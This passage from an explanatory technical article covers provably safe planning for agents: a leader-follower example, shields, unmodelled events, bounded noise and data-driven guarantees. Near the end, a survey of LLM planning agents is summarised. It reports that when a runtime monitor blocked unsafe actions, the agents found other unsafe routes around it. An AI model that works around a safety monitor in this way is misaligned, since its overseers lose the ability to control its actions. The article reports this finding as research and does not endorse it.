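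| Agents with partial observation | Requirement | Time | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | avoid with probability one | unlimited | EXPTIME-complete |
| One agent | reach and avoid with probability one | unlimited | EXPTIME-complete |
| One agent | keep the risk below a positive limit | unlimited | undecidable |
| One agent against an opponent | reach with probability one | unlimited | 2-EXPTIME-complete |
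| Two or more teammates | reach with probability one | unlimited | undecidable |
| Three players | avoid on every run | unlimited | undecidable |

With a fixed deadline, a planner can in principle decide all of these by trying every policy, but there are soon too many to try. If an agent has three moves to choose from and receives one of two observations after each move, a ten-step policy must cover 1,023 possible histories. Each agent then has $3^{1023}$ possible policies, a number with 489 digits.

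Because the problem is undecidable, no method works for every team, but a planner can still solve particular cases by restricting what the agents may do. If the leader and the follower agree on the leader's whole route beforehand and every move succeeds, the follower never needs to see the leader, as with the two blind agents that share a plan in the work on local shields.

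## Does zero in the model mean zero in the world?

A planner proves that the probability of reaching a forbidden state is zero in a model, but the agents act in the real world. Critics of the zero-probability rule focus most on this gap. The proof depends only on which transitions the model lists as possible, so it holds even if the designer gets all their probabilities wrong. It does not cover a transition that the designer left off the list.

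### A leader that once moves too fast

Suppose the designer assumes that the leader has speed 1 and sets $D = 2$. At a gap of 2, the follower steps towards the leader, as its shield requires. The leader then takes a double step away, and the gap becomes 3. The agents have reached a state that had probability zero in the model.

A double step doesn't always do harm. Suppose the follower steps towards the leader whenever the gap isn't zero. If the gap starts at zero, it never exceeds 1 while the leader keeps to speed 1, and one double step raises it to at most 2. But if the leader keeps walking away, the follower can't close the gap, and a second double step breaks the rule. With a limit of $D$, this follower can withstand any $D-1$ double steps in a run. A designer can include this bound in the model by adding a counter for the leader's remaining double steps. With no bound on their number,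 the winning region on an endless line is empty.

The probability of failure also stays small if the omitted event is rare and the run is short. Until the first double step, everything that happens is possible in the model, so the follower is safe. If the leader takes a double step with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, then

$$\Pr(\text{reach AVOID within } T \text{ steps}) \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^T \le T\varepsilon.$$

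If the model omits an event with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a forbidden state at each step, the risk over a run of 1,000 steps is at most 0.001. A careful plan can then no longer guarantee zero risk, but its risk is still low over a run of that length. Over unlimited time, the bound rises to one.

An expected-cost plan, by contrast, is barely affected by omitting a very rare event but can be wrong if a probability is misestimated. In the earlier example, standing still at the limit was worth 0.5 because it earned 1 but had a 0.01 probability of a penalty of 50 if the leader stepped away. Including an omitted double step with probability one in a million would lower this value by only 0.00005. But if the true probability that the leader steps away is 0.03, standing still is worth $1 - 0.03 \times 50 = -0.5$ and is the wrong choice.

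Such errors are easy to make. A planner that watches this leader for 100 steps has a 19 per cent chance of seeing it step away at most once, and would then estimate the probability at 0.01 or less. The expected-cost plan is also robust to omissions only if the penalty for them is moderate. If the penalty for losing the leader were 50 million, the same one-in-a-million event would lower the value by 50.

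### Assumed limits on a real car

In *Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification*, Narasimhan, Bhat and Chinchali (2023) tested a physical system similar to the running example. A small robot car had to follow an unpredictable leader at a distance of at least 0.2 metres, while a remote computer set the follower's speed over Wi-Fi. The model included an assumed range of speeds for the leader and an upper limit on the network delay.

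Because the computer works from old sensor readings, the state in this model consists of the last known situation, the actions taken since then and the current delay. If the designer knows only the longest possible delay, the shield treats every delay as that long. In the recorded tests, the car broke the distance rule only when it had no shield. The shielded car stayed less than 1.25 metres behind on average with delays under 100 milliseconds, and about 1.5 metres behind with delays around 200 milliseconds.

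The car used a shield with a probability threshold of 0.95. Narasimhan and colleagues argue that perfect safety over a network reduces efficiency too much, and they found that lowering the required probability slightly made the agents considerably more efficient.

The guarantee for the follower on the line depends on the assumed delay. If the follower learns the leader's position $\tau$ steps late, the leader can be up to $\tau + 1$ positions from the reported one by the end of the current step, so the smallest distance the follower can guarantee is $\tau + 1$. A designer who expects delays of at most two steps could choose $D = 3$, but a delay of three steps would then void the guarantee. A congested network may have no limit on its delay comparable to a motor's physical top speed.

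### Noise without bounds

Real robots move through continuous space, and engineers often model their errors as Gaussian noise. This is the familiar bell curve, which gives errors beyond any given size a positive probability. With such an error $w$ in each step, the new gap is

$$z' = z + u - v + w.$$

Whatever the follower does, the new gap exceeds $D$ with positive probability. The deletion algorithm therefore removes every permitted gap in its first round.

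The actual risk may be negligible. Suppose $D$ is 3 metres, the error has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the leader stands still and the follower can correct the whole gap at every step. Breaking the distance rule then takes an error of ten standard deviations, which has a probability of about $1.5 \times 10^{-23}$. At one step per second, the total risk over the age of the universe is less than one in 100,000. The zero-probability rule rejects this follower, just as it rejects one whose error has a standard deviation of 3 metres and which breaks the distance rule in about a third of its steps.

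In most continuous models with Gaussian noise, no policy has zero probability of reaching a forbidden state. One exception is when the agent can avoid the noise. For example, a robot whose wheels slip only when they turn can avoid slipping by stopping. Another is when the noise affects only quantities that have no bearing on safety.

A designer can make the rule attainable again by assuming that the error never exceeds some bound $b$. If the leader moves at most 1 metre per step, the follower must be able to move $1 + b$ metres per step, so that at the distance limit it can make up for both the leader's move and the worst error. $D$ must also be at least $1 + b$.

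With a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and $b = 0.5$, the follower needs a speed of 1.5 metres per step. A Gaussian error exceeds $b$ in magnitude with probability $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$ per step, which gives a 44 per cent chance of at least one such error in a million steps. Raising $b$ to 0.6 and the speed to 1.6 metres per step reduces this chance to 0.2 per cent. The plan's probability of failure is zero in the truncated model, but in the world it only has a small positive upper limit.

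That small limit relies on the noise being Gaussian even far from its mean, where there are hardly any data. If the designer knows only the mean and standard deviation, the probability of an error of five standard deviations or more could be as high as 4 per cent per step, by Chebyshev's inequality. A mechanical stop that physically limits the error is a much better reason to assume a bound than a Gaussian cut-off chosen for convenience.

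### Never entering, almost surely arriving

Once disturbances have a bound, a controller can combine strict avoidance with a goal even in continuous space. In July 2026, Kordabad, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications*, presented such a controller for systems of the form

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + C w_k,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the control and $w$ a random disturbance from a bounded set $W$. The controller must never let the state enter the avoid set under any disturbance in $W$. It must also bring the state to a target with probability one and keep it there.

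For avoidance, the proof uses a function $g$ that is negative exactly on the avoid set. The controller may choose only moves that keep $g$ at or above zero for every disturbance in $W$. For arrival, a second function $r$ measures how far the system is from finishing. Outside the target, $r$ must fall by at least a fixed amount $\delta$ with at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ at every step. Enough falls in a row bring the system to the target, and such a run almost surely occurs eventually. Inside the target, a separate controller keeps the state there whatever the disturbance.

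The controller uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. It leaves more room for disturbances in the later steps of each plan. In the simulations, a robot could move up to 0.15 in each direction per step, and a disturbance could shift it by up to 0.03. By the sixth planned step, disturbances could shift the robot by a total of 0.18, so the plan had to leave that much room.

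The tests involved one simulated robot and no hardware. The robot moved between targets in two rooms joined by a sliding door, and completed its tasks even when two of the targets moved. It could start from a region about four times as large as an earlier method allowed.

The assumptions are substantial. The designer must know the linear model and the set $W$. $W$, the avoid set and the target set must all be convex, meaning that they have no holes or dents. The disturbances must be independent and follow the same distribution at every step, and small ones must have positive probability. Some controller must also be able to keep the state inside the target set under every disturbance. Kordabad and colleagues prove that the planner will find another plan at the next step, but only for a run without disturbances. A disturbance might therefore push the robot to a place where no plan meets the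 constraints, and the proof of avoidance requires such a plan.

For the leader and follower, the leader's move can serve as the disturbance. The permitted gaps form a convex set, unlike the forbidden gaps, which lie on both sides of them, so the designer can make the permitted gaps the target and require the follower to stay there. That part of the proof covers every disturbance in $W$, so it would also hold against a leader that chose its moves deliberately, as long as the leader stayed within its assumed speed.

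### When the other agent's habits come from data

If the designer has only recordings of the other agent, the data can show that a move is possible but not that it is impossible. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, divide a continuous space into regions and use samples of the noise to estimate a range for the probability of moving from one region to another. For a transition that never occurs in $N$ samples, the upper end $p$ of the range satisfies

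$$(1-p)^N = \beta/2,$$

where $\beta$ is the permitted chance that the range is wrong. With 10,000 samples and $\beta = 0.05$, $p$ is about 0.0004. If the model has a million transitions and all their ranges must be right together with 95 per cent confidence, $p$ rises to about 0.0018. It never reaches zero.

A designer who treated a transition as possible whenever the upper bound on its probability was above zero would usually have no safe action. Nazeri and colleagues instead compute a policy and a lower bound on its probability of reaching the goal safely. The bound holds with 95 per cent confidence.

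Another method plans for a set of probability distributions around the observed data. In *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measure the distance between two distributions by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. Their set contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the observed distribution, and the method plans for the worst of them at every step.

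In one test, a controller had to bring a room to the right temperature within 12 steps without letting it get too hot or too cold. The required probability of success was 0.9. Plans based directly on the raw sample met this requirement in 54 per cent of trials with one observation and 86 per cent with 40. The robust plans met it in 99 or 100 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also simulated two systems that only had to stay safe, each for 10,000 runs. The plans used five observations of the disturbance.

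| System | Radius | Permitted violation rate | Measured violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension, 40 steps | 0.1 | 10% | 0.7% |
| One dimension, 40 steps | 0.01 | 10% | 8.2% |
| Four dimensions, 100 steps | 0.1 | 8% | 1.9% |

No controller could have met the zero-probability rule in the one-dimensional system. The state had to stay at or above −2, but from a start of −0.5 the worst disturbance takes it to −2.475 even with the strongest control. The robust method still found a useful plan. Chen and colleagues point out that their guarantee holds only if the true distribution lies in the chosen set. Five observations are weak evidence that it does, so the radius may not be large enough elsewhere, even though violation rates were low in these simulations.

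A designer can also predict the other agent's path and draw a region around the prediction with a stated error rate. Conformal prediction, a common way to do this, sets the size of the region from the errors of earlier predictions. Suppose the designer has 99 recorded runs that were not used to build the predictor. The designer finds the largest prediction error in each run and uses the 95th smallest of these as the radius of the region. If the new run is of the same kind as the recorded ones, the leader leaves the region at some point with probability at most 5 per cent. A follower that stays within $D$ of every position in the region therefore breaks the rule with probability at most 5 per cent.

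Using the largest of the 99 errors lowers this limit to 1 per cent. In general, the lowest error rate that $n$ runs can support is $1/(n+1)$, unless the region covers every possible position. The new run must also resemble the old ones, which is doubtful when agents react to each other. If the leader speeds up whenever this follower comes close, recordings made with a more distant follower may give too small a region.

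### Rules written in ordinary language

Even if the model is accurate, the plan can be wrong when the formal rule doesn't express what people meant. This matters for planners built on large language models, which often start from an instruction in ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, check and enforce rules for such planners. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the language models' translations into a standard planning language had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues attribute false assurance to translations that are valid formulas but have the wrong meaning.

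Suppose somebody writes, "The follower must always stay within two places of the leader." Using the symbol $\Box$ for "always", the correct rule is

$$\Box\,(|z| \le 2), \qquad\text{but a translator might write}\qquad \Box\,(z \le 2).$$

Both formulas are valid. Since $z$ is negative when the follower is ahead, the wrong one allows the follower to be any distance ahead. A planner could then prove that the probability of breaking this rule is zero even if the follower ends up far ahead. A person could catch the mistake by checking a few cases, such as a gap of −5, which satisfies the formula but violates the sentence. An expected-cost plan has the same problem, since somebody has to define which situations incur the cost.

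The survey finds that monitoring during execution is the most mature way to enforce rules on these agents. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65 per cent. But the guarantees it provides cover only single steps or short periods, unlike those of a shield built from the winning region. In another study, a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly.

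Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest certainty rating because each is based on one or two studies in narrow domains. The exact percentages may change considerably, but the difference between a valid formula and a correct one doesn't depend on them.

### Watching the assumptions

Defenders of the zero-probability rule can reply that its assumptions are explicit, so the agents can check them while they act. The follower's program can compare each of the leader's moves with the list in the model, and one double step proves the list wrong. An assumption that the leader steps away with probability 0.01 is harder to test, because reliably distinguishing 0.01 from 0.03 takes several hundred observations.

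If the follower is at the limit when the leader first takes a double step, the monitor detects the error only as the rule is broken, which is too late for a warning to help. The designer can prevent this by planning for a limit of $D - 1$ instead of $D$. The shield then keeps $|z - v|$ at or below $D - 2$, so the first double step takes the gap to at most $D$. The monitor can raise the alarm while the agents are still within the real limit, and the follower can call the leader back. This method reduces the allowed distance by one unit and works only if the leader responds.

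Under partial observation, a monitor can check whether the belief support is empty. If it is, no state in the model is consistent with what the follower has just seen, so the model must be wrong. But an error in the model may not produce this contradiction. A leader that takes a double step in fog may end up somewhere it could also have reached at normal speed, or the follower may see nothing until the leader is out of range.

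A monitor also cannot confirm that the list of moves is complete, no matter how long the leader goes without taking a double step. If the designer can change the leader, a speed limiter is better evidence than a longer record of its moves, because it rules out the double step in the world as well as in the model.
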